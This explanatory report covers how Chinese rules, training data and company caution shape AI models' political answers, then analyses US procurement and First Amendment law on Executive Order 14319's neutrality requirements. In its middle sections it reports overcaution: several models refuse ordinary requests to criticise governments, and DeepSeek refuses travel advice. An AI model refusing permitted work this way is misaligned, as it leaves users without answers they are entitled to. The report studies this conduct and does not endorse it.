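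The China Media Project tested "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek and found that their answers still followed official narratives. Training a model not to refuse does not necessarily correct what it has learned about Xinjiang, so someone who checks only for refusals may wrongly conclude that the model no longer follows those narratives.

Further training for another purpose can leave the restrictions in place. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 to work well in Japanese. When Colville and colleagues asked it about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it said it was inclined to support the government's official position.

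Findings conflict on whether censorship carries over through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its political restrictions. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship did not carry over. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed. The new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

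CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. It studied only one pairing of models and did not establish why the restrictions disappeared. The subject of the training material may be part of the reason, since CTGT wanted a model for financial reasoning and answers about options pricing are unlikely to contain views on Xinjiang that a student model could copy. The model a developer starts from probably matters too, because its existing political tendencies carry over.

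### How much is due to the rules?

The filing rules are one of several possible causes. Chinese training data already reflect decades of censorship, and state media supply much of what remains. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public training dataset for text that closely matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found more than 3.1 million matches, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

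To test whether state-scripted news changes a model's answers, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and a random sample of Chinese web pages had weaker effects.

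Western models show signs of the same influence. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 84% of the time, and Claude Opus 88% of the time. China's filing rules cannot explain this, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers these models to the mainland public.

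Company caution is another possible cause, and it is not unique to China. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, covers ten models, most of them American. Researchers in Australia asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid such refusals. The Board could not determine what caused the refusals in the other models.

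The rules can also make companies cautious. Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government even when the user wasn't trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism, so they were not refusing because they confused it with organising. A company that faces a penalty for a forbidden answer, but little penalty for an unnecessary refusal, has a reason to block both criticism and organising.

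Pan and Xu tried to rule out other explanations. Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and US models, so the language of the question cannot explain most of that gap. The gap was also smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that differences in capability do not fully explain it. This is weaker evidence against censored training data as the cause, because censorship removes information about the most sensitive subjects and could produce the same pattern.

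The experiment with matched requests is less open to that objection. A model needs much the same knowledge to plan a petition in Beijing as in Washington, so missing information can hardly explain a 62-point gap. But US models also had a 23-point gap, and their developers don't have to satisfy Chinese officials. If whatever caused that gap affected the Chinese models equally, causes specific to Chinese developers would account for the other 39 points or so. Those causes probably include the filing rules, along with differences in training data and in what customers want.

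Release dates also offer some evidence that the rules increase refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The three later Chinese models refused at least three times as often, while refusal rates for US models changed little. But the Chinese models come from different companies, and ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness.

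A better design would compare versions of the same model that differ in whether they need a filing. Suppose a Chinese developer makes one version for companies' internal use, which is exempt, and another for a public chatbot. Researchers run both without filters and ask sensitive questions about China, along with matched questions about another country:

| | Questions about China refused | Matched questions refused |
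|---|---|---|
| Internal version | 20% | 8% |
| Public version | 50% | 11% |
| Increase | 30 points | 3 points |

In this invented example, the increase specific to China is 27 points. Companies may be more careful with any consumer product, so the researchers should make the same comparison for a foreign developer that needs no filing. If the foreign developer's increase specific to China is 5 points, the estimated effect of the rules falls to 22 points. That estimate could be too low, because a developer that plans to file later may also restrict its internal version.

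Officials could measure the effect of the review more accurately with records they may already have. When a company has to adjust its model several times before it is accepted, officials could ask the first and last versions the same questions to see what the review changed. This would still miss anything the company did in advance because it expected a review.

### Chinese models abroad

The Interim Measures do not cover services offered only outside mainland China, but their effects can still spread abroad because a separate foreign version costs money. Moonshot's international website appears to use some of the same screening as its Chinese service. Colville and colleagues link the site's interrupted answers to an algorithm Moonshot filed with the Chinese regulator in March 2024.

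Chinese models spread further when their weights are open. In the first half of 2025, 39% of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. The licences often do not require developers to name the original model, so users may not know that a local chatbot is built on a Chinese one. A US agency can ask a vendor about changes made for a foreign government, but ordinary customers have no such procedure.

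NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, runs on DeepSeek's V3 model, and DeepSeek's staff helped build the chatbot. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including firms that had built on Chinese models, and found some official Chinese influence in all of them. The study was qualitative and covered selected subjects, so it shows that the influence is widespread but not how often users encounter it.

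For many uses, China's rules may rarely change what a model says. The software company Cursor based a coding model on the Chinese model Kimi, and programmers seldom need to ask a coding model about Taiwan. But the restrictions can also affect answers on unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

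### Foreign companies in China

The rules also affect which foreign models people in China can use. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, six months before the Interim Measures took effect, so the rules are not the only barrier. Foreign companies can file their own services, as Apple and Samsung did, or build on a Chinese model that has already been filed, in which case they only need to register.

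A company that uses a Chinese model only for its products in China keeps the effect of the rules inside China. If Quillmoor used a filed Chinese model for its app in Shanghai and its own model everywhere else, only the users in Shanghai would get the Chinese model's restrictions, and Quillmoor would not need to retrain its own model.

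## When may the US government attach conditions to what it buys?

The US government has wide freedom to specify the product it buys. It has less freedom to use a contract to control how a supplier runs its business, and less still to control what the supplier sells to other customers. Executive Order 14319 mainly sets a standard for the model an agency receives, so it looks fairly secure under ordinary purchasing law. Free speech law adds separate limits.

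### The freedom to choose a supplier

The leading case on this freedom is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). A 1936 law required companies with federal supply contracts worth more than $10,000 to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality, as determined by the secretary of labor. The secretary divided the steel industry into six "localities", some covering a dozen states. Seven steel producers that paid less than the new minimum sued, arguing that a locality could not be that large. An appeals court suspended the wage rule for the whole industry for more than a year, during which the government bought over $65 million of iron and steel without it.

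The Supreme Court dismissed the case. It reasoned that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms, so a company that hopes to sell to it has no right to better terms. In the Court's view, Congress had only instructed its own purchasing agents and had not regulated private business, even though Congress openly wanted to keep public money away from employers that drove wages down.

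*Perkins* gives a president only limited support, because Congress had imposed the wage condition in that case. Congress did not write the Unbiased AI Principles, so the president needs another source of authority for them.

### What the president may require

Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, to attach conditions to federal purchases. The Act lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing. Courts disagree about whether an order under the Act only has to serve that purpose or must rest on a specific purchasing power that Congress has given agencies.

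The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, takes the more generous view. Its main precedent is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price rises, then denied contracts above $5 million to companies that exceeded them. Labour unions sued, and they had a good argument that the policy could raise costs, because an agency might have to reject the lowest bidder.

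The D.C. Circuit upheld Carter's order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, to economy and efficiency. It reasoned that the limits would hold down prices in negotiated contracts and that, if they slowed inflation across the country, the government would pay less in future. The judges warned that they were not giving the president a "blank check", but they had accepted an effect on the whole economy as a reason to uphold a purchasing condition.

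The D.C. Circuit accepted a much weaker link in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003). President George W. Bush had ordered contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. He argued in the order that workers who know their rights are more productive. The judges admitted that someone could argue "with a straight face" that the notices would have the opposite effect or none, but they upheld the order under *Kahn*'s "lenient standards". The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concludes that even an "attenuated link" may be enough.

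A purchasing order that conflicts with another statute is invalid even if it is linked to efficiency. In 1995 President Bill Clinton barred agencies from giving contracts over $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The Justice Department argued that every court to consider the question had read the president's purchasing power broadly. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because federal labour law lets employers hire permanent replacements. Congress had also considered and failed to pass a bill banning the practice. The dispute had wide significance because federal contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people, or 22% of the workforce.

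### The vaccine-mandate cases

Other appeals courts took a stricter view after President Joe Biden used the Procurement Act to require Covid-19 vaccinations. His September 2021 order made contractors follow guidance from a federal task force. The guidance required vaccination for employees who worked on a covered federal contract and for anyone who shared a workplace with them. The Fifth Circuit noted that nearly all federal contractors had to consent to this guidance even though officials could amend it later.

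Seven states and a builders' trade group persuaded a court to block the mandate. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit kept the block in place for them but not nationwide. The judges accepted that vaccination might make contractors more efficient, but held that this was not enough to authorize the mandate. They reasoned that the act's statement of purpose gives the president no power of its own, so he can only direct agencies to use powers that other provisions give them.

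Those provisions let an agency "specify its needs" and describe the function, performance or design of what it wants. The agency may add restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or another law allows. The Eleventh Circuit read this as letting agencies set "specific, output-related standards" for purchases, but not health rules for suppliers' employees. The judges added that when Congress wants purchasing to serve a wider policy, it passes a law, such as the one that bars contracts with companies convicted of certain air pollution offences. They also expected Congress to clearly authorise a power of such economic and political importance before a president could use it.

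The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023), quotes the court's conclusion that the act does not authorise a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient". The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the mandate in April 2023, but withdrew that ruling after Biden revoked the order.

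Courts then split differently over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage order in February 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that the Ninth Circuit had ruled against the order about three months earlier, while the Tenth Circuit had rejected a challenge to it. The Supreme Court declined to review the Tenth Circuit's decision. The Fifth Circuit vacated its own ruling as moot less than two months after issuing it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden* case page. The outcome of a challenge can therefore depend heavily on where a company sues.

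### Does the AI order pass?

Executive Order 14319 does not name the Procurement Act. The Federal Register text cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". This omission does not by itself invalidate the order, because government lawyers can identify a statute in court, and the Procurement Act is the obvious candidate.

The order should easily pass the test in *Kahn*. The D.C. Circuit counted quality and suitability as part of economy and efficiency, and a model that gives false or slanted answers is less suitable for most government work. The order's argument about accuracy is also more closely related to the purchase than Bush's theory about notices and productivity.

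The order probably passes the Eleventh Circuit's stricter test too. Requiring a model to answer factual questions truthfully sets a standard for its output, and agencies already have the power to set such standards. The order is also far narrower than the vaccine mandate because it applies to one kind of product and does not regulate anyone's health.

The order is most vulnerable where an agency doesn't need political neutrality. If the Army buys a Quillmoor model solely to check software for errors, the model's views on immigration may never matter. A bidder could argue that the neutrality term restricts competition more than the Army's needs require. OMB reduces this risk by letting agencies weigh the two principles according to the planned use, but the order still requires both in every new contract for a language model.

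Quillmoor could also argue that the order's rule about what developers may encode in a model regulates its conduct and not just its product. The government could reply that development determines what the model does, so a buyer may set terms for it, much as a buyer of steel beams may specify how the manufacturer tests the steel. That reply is persuasive if the rule applies only to the model the government buys, but not if it also applies to Quillmoor's other models.

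### Buying or regulating?

A purchasing condition can conflict with another law even if the government has the authority to impose it. Courts may then ask whether the government is acting as a buyer or using its purchases to regulate. The Supreme Court's main answers come from cases about state governments.

*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) concerned Wisconsin's three-year ban on buying from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years, with each violation confirmed by a court. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the ban was a punishment for labour violations, and Congress had left such penalties to the federal system. *Gould* suggests testing a condition by whether it punishes conduct that has nothing to do with how the supplier performs the contract.

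The Court reached the opposite result in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), known as *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour wanted to avoid strikes, so its project manager negotiated a labour agreement in which the unions promised not to strike for ten years. The agency required every contractor on the project to accept the agreement. Non-union builders objected that federal labour law prevented the state from imposing it. The Court unanimously upheld the requirement because a private developer could have made the same deal to finish a project on time. Under *Boston Harbor*, a condition looks like buying if it applies to a particular job and a private customer with similar needs might impose it.

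In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska offered timber from its own land on condition that the buyer process it in Alaska before shipping it out. South-Central wanted to export unprocessed logs, mostly to Japan. Four justices concluded that Alaska could set terms in the timber market, where it was a seller, but could not use them to control the separate market for processing. They asked whether a condition has a "substantial regulatory effect" outside the market in which the state is trading. South-Central won, but this part of the opinion carries less weight than the rulings in *Gould* and *Boston Harbor* because only four justices joined it.

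The same reasoning applies only partly to federal purchases. *South-Central Timber* rests on a constitutional rule against state interference with interstate and foreign trade, and that rule does not bind the federal government. *Gould* and *Boston Harbor* concern conflicts between state action and federal labour law. But the D.C. Circuit applies their distinction to presidential orders too, at least in labour cases, because a president cannot override a statute either.

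That court classified Bush's notice order as regulatory because it applied "across the board" and was not tailored to any particular setting. It still upheld the order because it didn't conflict with labour law. Another Bush order told agencies neither to require nor to forbid agreements like the one in Boston. A trial judge ruled that the president lacked authority for part of that order and that it conflicted with labour law, but the appeals court reversed the ruling, according to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court.

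The AI order is probably also regulatory under the D.C. Circuit's standard, since it covers language models across the whole government. But being regulatory would not by itself make it unlawful. The labour cases depended on whether an order conflicted with a detailed federal statute, and no comparable statute protects a developer's choice of its model's political slant.

### Three terms for Quillmoor

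Consider three terms that an agency might put in a contract with Quillmoor:

| Test | The delivered model must be neutral | Quillmoor may use only neutral AI in its own offices | Quillmoor may sell only neutral models to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to economy and efficiency (*Kahn*) | Close | Weak | Weak |
| Existing agency power (*Georgia*) | Probably yes | Probably no | Almost certainly no |
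| Would a private buyer ask for it? (*Boston Harbor*) | Quite possibly | Rarely | Very rarely |
| Effect outside the purchase (*South-Central Timber*) | Little | On the supplier's business | On other markets |

A contract term about the model an agency receives is an ordinary purchasing condition. A newspaper buying a chatbot for its readers might also require it to treat political parties evenly. If an agency required this, its main difficulty would be showing that it needed neutrality for the planned use.

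Whether the government may impose the term about Quillmoor's own offices depends on what the company uses the AI for. If Quillmoor uses a chatbot to draft a report for the agency, the chatbot's slant could carry into the report, so a rule about that chatbot protects what the agency is buying. If Quillmoor uses it to plan staff holidays, the agency receives nothing from it. A neutrality rule for that use would resemble the vaccine mandate, although a court following *Chao* might still accept an argument about productivity.

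Executive Order 14398, a separate order on DEI signed in March 2026, shows how far the current administration will go with such terms. It targets contractors' own treatment of people by race, in areas such as hiring, promotion and training. In *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, Koses (2026) told GSA's contracting officers to make every effort to add the resulting clause to existing contracts by 24 July, and to consider terminating the contract of any supplier that refused. The clause covers conduct "in connection with the performance of work under this contract" and extends to subcontractors down the supply chain.

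That clause fits the Eleventh Circuit's idea of output-related standards less well than the AI order does. But the government can also defend the clause on the ground that federal statutes already prohibit much racial discrimination by employers. No general statute requires companies to use politically neutral AI in their offices.

The third term would turn a purchasing condition into something close to market-wide licensing for any company that needed federal work. The government could argue from *Kahn* that if every model were neutral, agencies would have more suitable products to choose from and might pay less. But Carter's limits applied to the prices and wages that made up the government's costs, while a rule about Quillmoor's public chatbot is much less directly connected to any federal saving. The rule would also go beyond the AI order, which covers only what agencies procure.

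### State governments as AI buyers

States have also begun to set conditions for the AI they buy or use. In September 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to write purchasing guidelines for generative AI. The guidelines, published in 2024, require vendors to disclose generative AI in the products they offer. A Connecticut law passed in 2023 requires state agencies to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before using it. These rules focus on disclosure and discrimination, not political neutrality.

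*Gould*, *Boston Harbor* and *South-Central Timber* apply directly to states. California can insist on knowing what is in a chatbot it buys for its benefits offices. Refusing to buy from Quillmoor until the company changed the chatbot it sells in Texas would be much harder to defend in court. In December 2025, President Trump, who has opposed many state AI laws, ordered his staff to propose a federal law that would override them but exempt state purchasing.

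### How to challenge a condition

Agencies normally have to publish a purchasing rule for public comment if it significantly affects contractors. The general law on federal rulemaking exempts contracts from this requirement, but a separate procurement statute imposes it, usually with a 60-day comment period. Agencies can temporarily skip the comment period in urgent circumstances.

A class deviation lets an agency change its contracts before formal rulemaking. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) announced that GSA would make a broad set of changes as deviations, then hold formal rulemaking with a full comment period. A deviation may have no fixed end date. The one for the DEI clause took effect immediately and lasts until GSA rescinds it or the government writes it into the regulations.

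A supplier could argue that an agency used a deviation to avoid the comment requirement. This argument would be weaker against GSA's AI clause, because GSA invited comments on a draft and rewrote it in response. Even if the argument succeeded, it might only delay a clause, since the agency could hold the comment period and adopt the same clause again.

Suppliers can sue much more easily than they could in 1940. Under *Perkins*, bidders lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Congress loosened that rule for wage determinations, a change the D.C. Circuit interpreted in *George v. Mitchell* (1960), and judges later abandoned the rule more generally. The Eleventh Circuit still follows *Perkins* on the government's freedom to set terms, but not on standing. In *Chao*, the D.C. Circuit found in one sentence that a contractor subject to the notice order could sue.

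Quillmoor would therefore have a good claim to standing if it held a contract containing the neutrality term, or regularly bid for such contracts. It could also contest a single solicitation by arguing that the term unduly restricts competition. A subscriber who merely dislikes the order would have much more trouble establishing standing, because the order does not directly require anything of subscribers.

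The company would sue the officials who carry out the order. The main statute for challenging agency decisions does not treat the president as an agency, and the government argued in *Reich* that this protected Clinton's order from review. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, and later courts have cited the case for the principle that agency rules can be challenged even when they implement a presidential order.

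Section 5(c) of the AI order, which provides that the order creates no enforceable right, would not prevent such a suit either. Quillmoor would rely on the procurement statutes or the Constitution, not on the order, and a president cannot cancel statutory or constitutional rights by adding a clause to an order.

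## Does the First Amendment let a government buyer choose a model's viewpoint?

The government can probably choose the viewpoint of a model it buys for its own use, but it can't use the contract to control what the company says elsewhere. Under the First Amendment, courts are most hostile to rules that favour one viewpoint over another, but a buyer has to prefer some products to others. The question is harder when a company sells the same underlying model to the government and the public.

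No court has ruled on Executive Order 14319, and nobody appears to have sued over it. So both sides argue from older cases, mostly about grants, and from rulings in 2025 and 2026 on the administration's other orders against DEI.

### The case for the order

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, made the main argument for the order's legality in August 2025, in Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*. He accepts that the First Amendment probably protects what a model writes, either as the developer's speech or as speech that users have a right to receive. He still concludes that the order is probably constitutional, for three reasons:

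1. The government may choose the content of what it pays for.
2. The Unbiased AI Principles describe the product the government is buying.
3. The vendor stays free to sell any other model to anyone else.

The government's freedom to choose content comes from *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Congress funds family planning projects through the Title X programme, but the money may not support abortion as a method of family planning. Federal regulations barred project staff from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Clinics and doctors called this viewpoint discrimination, because staff could still encourage a patient to continue a pregnancy.

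The Court upheld the regulations, reasoning that the government may fund one activity without funding the alternative. For example, when Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy to promote democracy abroad, it did not also have to pay someone to promote communism and fascism.

Later decisions treat *Rust* as a case about government speech. When the government pays private people to deliver its own message, it may decide what the message is. Some chatbots fit this description well. If a benefits office puts Quillmoor's assistant on its website to explain who qualifies for help, most visitors will assume the answers come from the office.

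Government speech does not have to be neutral, so this argument would protect much more than the order. Under the First Amendment, an agency could buy a chatbot that argues for the president's policies, just as it could print a leaflet that does.

The argument is weaker when the government pays for a tool that other people use to express themselves. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred government-funded lawyers for poor people from challenging welfare laws, partly because the lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government. If a federal legal aid programme bought Quillmoor's assistant to draft clients' arguments, a ban on criticising federal policy would have the same problem. But most agencies buy chatbots for their own staff, and the government has a stronger claim to control what its staff produce for it.

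Rozenshtein's other two premises depend on the condition's scope. He calls the principles product specifications because they cover only the models an agency buys, not the rest of the vendor's business. In *Rust*, the clinics could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights if they kept that work separate from the funded project, and they could also turn down the money. Quillmoor can likewise sell a slanted chatbot to the public or decline federal work.

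### Speech outside the contract

Opponents of the order rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and most also had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some objected to adopting the policy because they feared it would make working with prostitutes harder and force them to censor privately funded discussions about preventing the disease.

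The Court struck down the policy requirement under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which bars the government from denying someone a benefit on a ground that infringes freedom of speech, even if that person has no right to the benefit. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is funding from those that use the funding to regulate speech elsewhere. The policy requirement did the latter, because a group that had declared its opposition to prostitution could not then claim to be neutral when spending its own money.

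The Court admitted that this line is "hardly clear", since officials can often redefine a programme to include the condition they want. An agency might say it is buying "a model from a company that makes only neutral models". In *Velazquez*, the Court had already warned that accepting every such definition would reduce the First Amendment to a "simple semantic exercise".

The government's concession in *Alliance for Open Society* suggests a more practical test. The government agreed that the spending restriction alone kept federal money from promoting prostitution, so the policy requirement had to be doing something more. A court could similarly ask whether a term in an AI contract helps the agency get a neutral model or only affects what the company does for other customers.

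The First Amendment also protects government contractors from retaliation for their opinions, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1996. In that case, Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and repeatedly criticised its commissioners, according to MTSU's *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*. The commissioners ended his contract, and he sued. The U.S. Justice Department sided with Umbehr, arguing in its brief that the Constitution barred the county from ending his contract because of his speech.

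On the same day, the Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*. Northlake, Illinois, had stopped using a towing company after its owner refused to contribute to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that the company could bring a First Amendment claim.

Courts judge cases like Umbehr's with a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Public Employee Speech*. A school board had dismissed a teacher for writing a letter to a local newspaper that criticised how the board and the superintendent had handled earlier proposals to raise money for schools. The Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking about public matters against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for the teacher.

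A contractor must first show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the government ended the contract because of that speech. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway. It can also win if its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Courts give some deference to the government's view of its own interests.

In cases about political allegiance, courts apply a related test of whether party affiliation is "an appropriate requirement" for doing the job effectively, according to FindLaw's text of *O'Hare*. A mayor might reasonably want a political ally as a speechwriter, but has no such reason to want one as a tow-truck driver.

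Rozenshtein accepts all these limits and argues that the order respects them. The Brennan Center is more worried about how officials will use the order. It argues that threatening a company's contracts over an offensive chatbot answer could violate the First Amendment, because the company would be penalised unless its product favoured the administration's views. A company with a good case might still give in, because a lawsuit is slow and the administration has a history of retaliation. R Street's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* also raises concerns about government overreach, although the think tank supports the administration's market-oriented AI plans.

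### One base model, two customers

The strongest objection to the order comes from how companies build models. Suppose Quillmoor trains one base model that favours free trade, then fine-tunes a government version until it no longer takes sides, while the public chatbot keeps the original slant.

The order can be read two ways in this case. Under section 3, agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles. An official could read this as covering every stage of training, including the one in which Quillmoor gave the base model its slant. Section 4 is narrower, requiring only contract terms under which "the procured LLM" complies with them, and the government version does comply.

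If the broader reading is right, Quillmoor would have to retrain the model it sells to everyone, and it could compare itself to the noncommercial radio and television stations in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984). A federal law barred these stations from broadcasting editorials if they received federal grants. Even a station that got 1% of its income from the grants could not use the other 99% to editorialise, because it had no way to separate its activities by source of funding. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, but said that Congress could have required stations to use separately funded affiliates for their editorials.

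The comparison is imperfect because the law barred the stations from editorialising with private money, while the order does not bar Quillmoor from selling a slanted model. Quillmoor's difficulty would be the cost of making two models, and the Supreme Court has accepted some costs of this kind. The clinics in *Rust* had to keep their abortion work physically and financially separate. In a 1983 case, the Court thought it reasonable to expect charities that wanted to lobby to set up a second organisation, because this was not "unduly burdensome".

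Cost could still matter in an extreme case. If a separate version needed only a new system prompt and cost Quillmoor $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, a court would probably treat it much like the charities' second organisation. If it needed retraining and cost $60 million, more than Quillmoor earned from the government, the company would in practice have to change its public model or leave the federal market. Quillmoor might lose even then, because the Court said in *Rust* that offering a choice between accepting and declining a subsidy had never by itself violated the First Amendment.

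Rozenshtein considers the shared-model objection the best response to his argument. He replies that the order targets judgments that developers "intentionally encode", which he takes to mean deliberate fine-tuning, not values a model absorbs from its original training data. He adds that developers can make separate fine-tuned versions of a base model for different customers, although he admits that this is "not trivial".

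The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues partly support him. Fine-tuning changed their models' values, but it may not remove every slant in a base model.

He also replies, more importantly in his view, that a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure. Anthropic and xAI were already publishing their system prompts when he wrote. If Quillmoor can comply by publishing a document, the government is hardly forcing it to change its public chatbot.

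This reply is persuasive for the order itself but not for every contract that followed. The Energy Department's clause, issued nine months later, bars a systematic slant even if the vendor discloses it. Disclosure also applies only to the neutrality requirement. If an official rejects an accurate answer about climate change as untruthful, publishing the system prompt will not help the vendor. The Brennan Center fears that officials will enforce the administration's own version of the truth in this way.

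A challenger would also quote the White House's statement about protecting Americans from biased AI, but judges would probably give it less weight than the order's text. In the recent DEI cases, judges mostly refused to strike down an order because of what its authors might have wanted.

### Vague terms and disfavoured views

The order leaves "ideological dogmas" undefined, but the Supreme Court tolerated language at least as vague in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). Congress had instructed the endowment, which gives grants to artists, to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. Performance artists argued that the instruction was too vague and discriminated against unconventional views. The Court agreed that the terms were "undeniably opaque" and might be unacceptable in a criminal law. But it held that vagueness does less harm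 when the government acts as a patron, and that a stricter rule on vagueness would threaten every programme that rewards "excellence".

*Finley* was a facial challenge, which attacks a law's text without waiting for officials to apply it. The Court did not decide whether the endowment could reject a particular artist because of their views. It warned that using subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints would present a different case.

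Recent disputes over DEI funding have depended on the same distinction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts. Another order made contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no DEI programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. The administration defended the orders partly by arguing that it had no obligation to subsidise anyone's speech. Adam Abelson, a federal trial judge in Maryland, blocked much of both orders. He asked whether a road grant would become "equity-related" if it paid to fill potholes in a poor neighbourhood instead of a rich one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge largely blocks Trump's executive orders ending federal support for DEI programs* (2025).

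Abelson defended his decision in a May 2025 opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Amendment and the Trump Administration's Anti-DEI Executive Orders* (2025). He wrote that "extinguish" described the orders' effect on speech better than "chill", because part of their explicit purpose was to silence certain views.

The Fourth Circuit overturned his injunction in February 2026. Its opinion, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), applied *Finley* to the order on "equity-related" funding. The judges reasoned that this order only instructed the president's own officials. They upheld the certification requirement because nobody has a First Amendment right to run a programme that breaks anti-discrimination law. If officials misread that law or ended a grant illegally, the recipient could sue over that decision.

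In a footnote, the court said it understood the instruction to end equity-related funding as applying only to what the government was paying for. Punishing an organisation because an employee listed pronouns in an email signature, for example, would raise the problem in *Alliance for Open Society*.

Three months later, researchers at the University of California won the kind of case that the Fourth Circuit had left open. Three agencies had ended their grants by form letter. The National Science Foundation, for example, used keyword searches to find grants to end, and the terminated grants suggested that it had looked for words like "equity" and "diversity". In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. The government argued that it was only choosing which programmes to fund, but the judges replied that the agencies had kept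 the programmes and removed individual researchers because of their perceived views.

*Thakur* matters for the AI order because the Ninth Circuit treated DEI as a viewpoint rather than a neutral topic. A contract term that names DEI as a forbidden dogma is therefore easier to attack than one that requires even treatment of all sides. OMB and GSA may have helped the government's case by dropping the reference to DEI. But the researchers in *Thakur* were expressing their own views, and the government did not claim that the grants paid for its own message, a claim it would probably make about a chatbot bought for federal staff.

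The closest ruling on a purchasing condition came from Judge Abelson on 14 October 2026. This time he refused to block the order at issue, Executive Order 14398, which bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities" while working under a federal contract. According to National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’*, he thought this phrase alone might well have violated the First Amendment. He let the order stand because it defines the phrase as "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity", which has a settled legal meaning and is already illegal.

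The groups that sued dropped the case two weeks later, but they had won useful concessions. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* reports that the government agreed a contractor may talk about historical racial disparities. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia are still challenging how agencies carry out the order, though on statutory grounds.

That reasoning gives the AI order little direct support, because "ideological dogmas" has no settled legal meaning and no general law prohibits a slanted chatbot. The government would have to rely instead on *Rust* and *Finley*, which would probably be enough to defeat a facial vagueness challenge, since the order, like the one on equity-related funding, instructs agencies.

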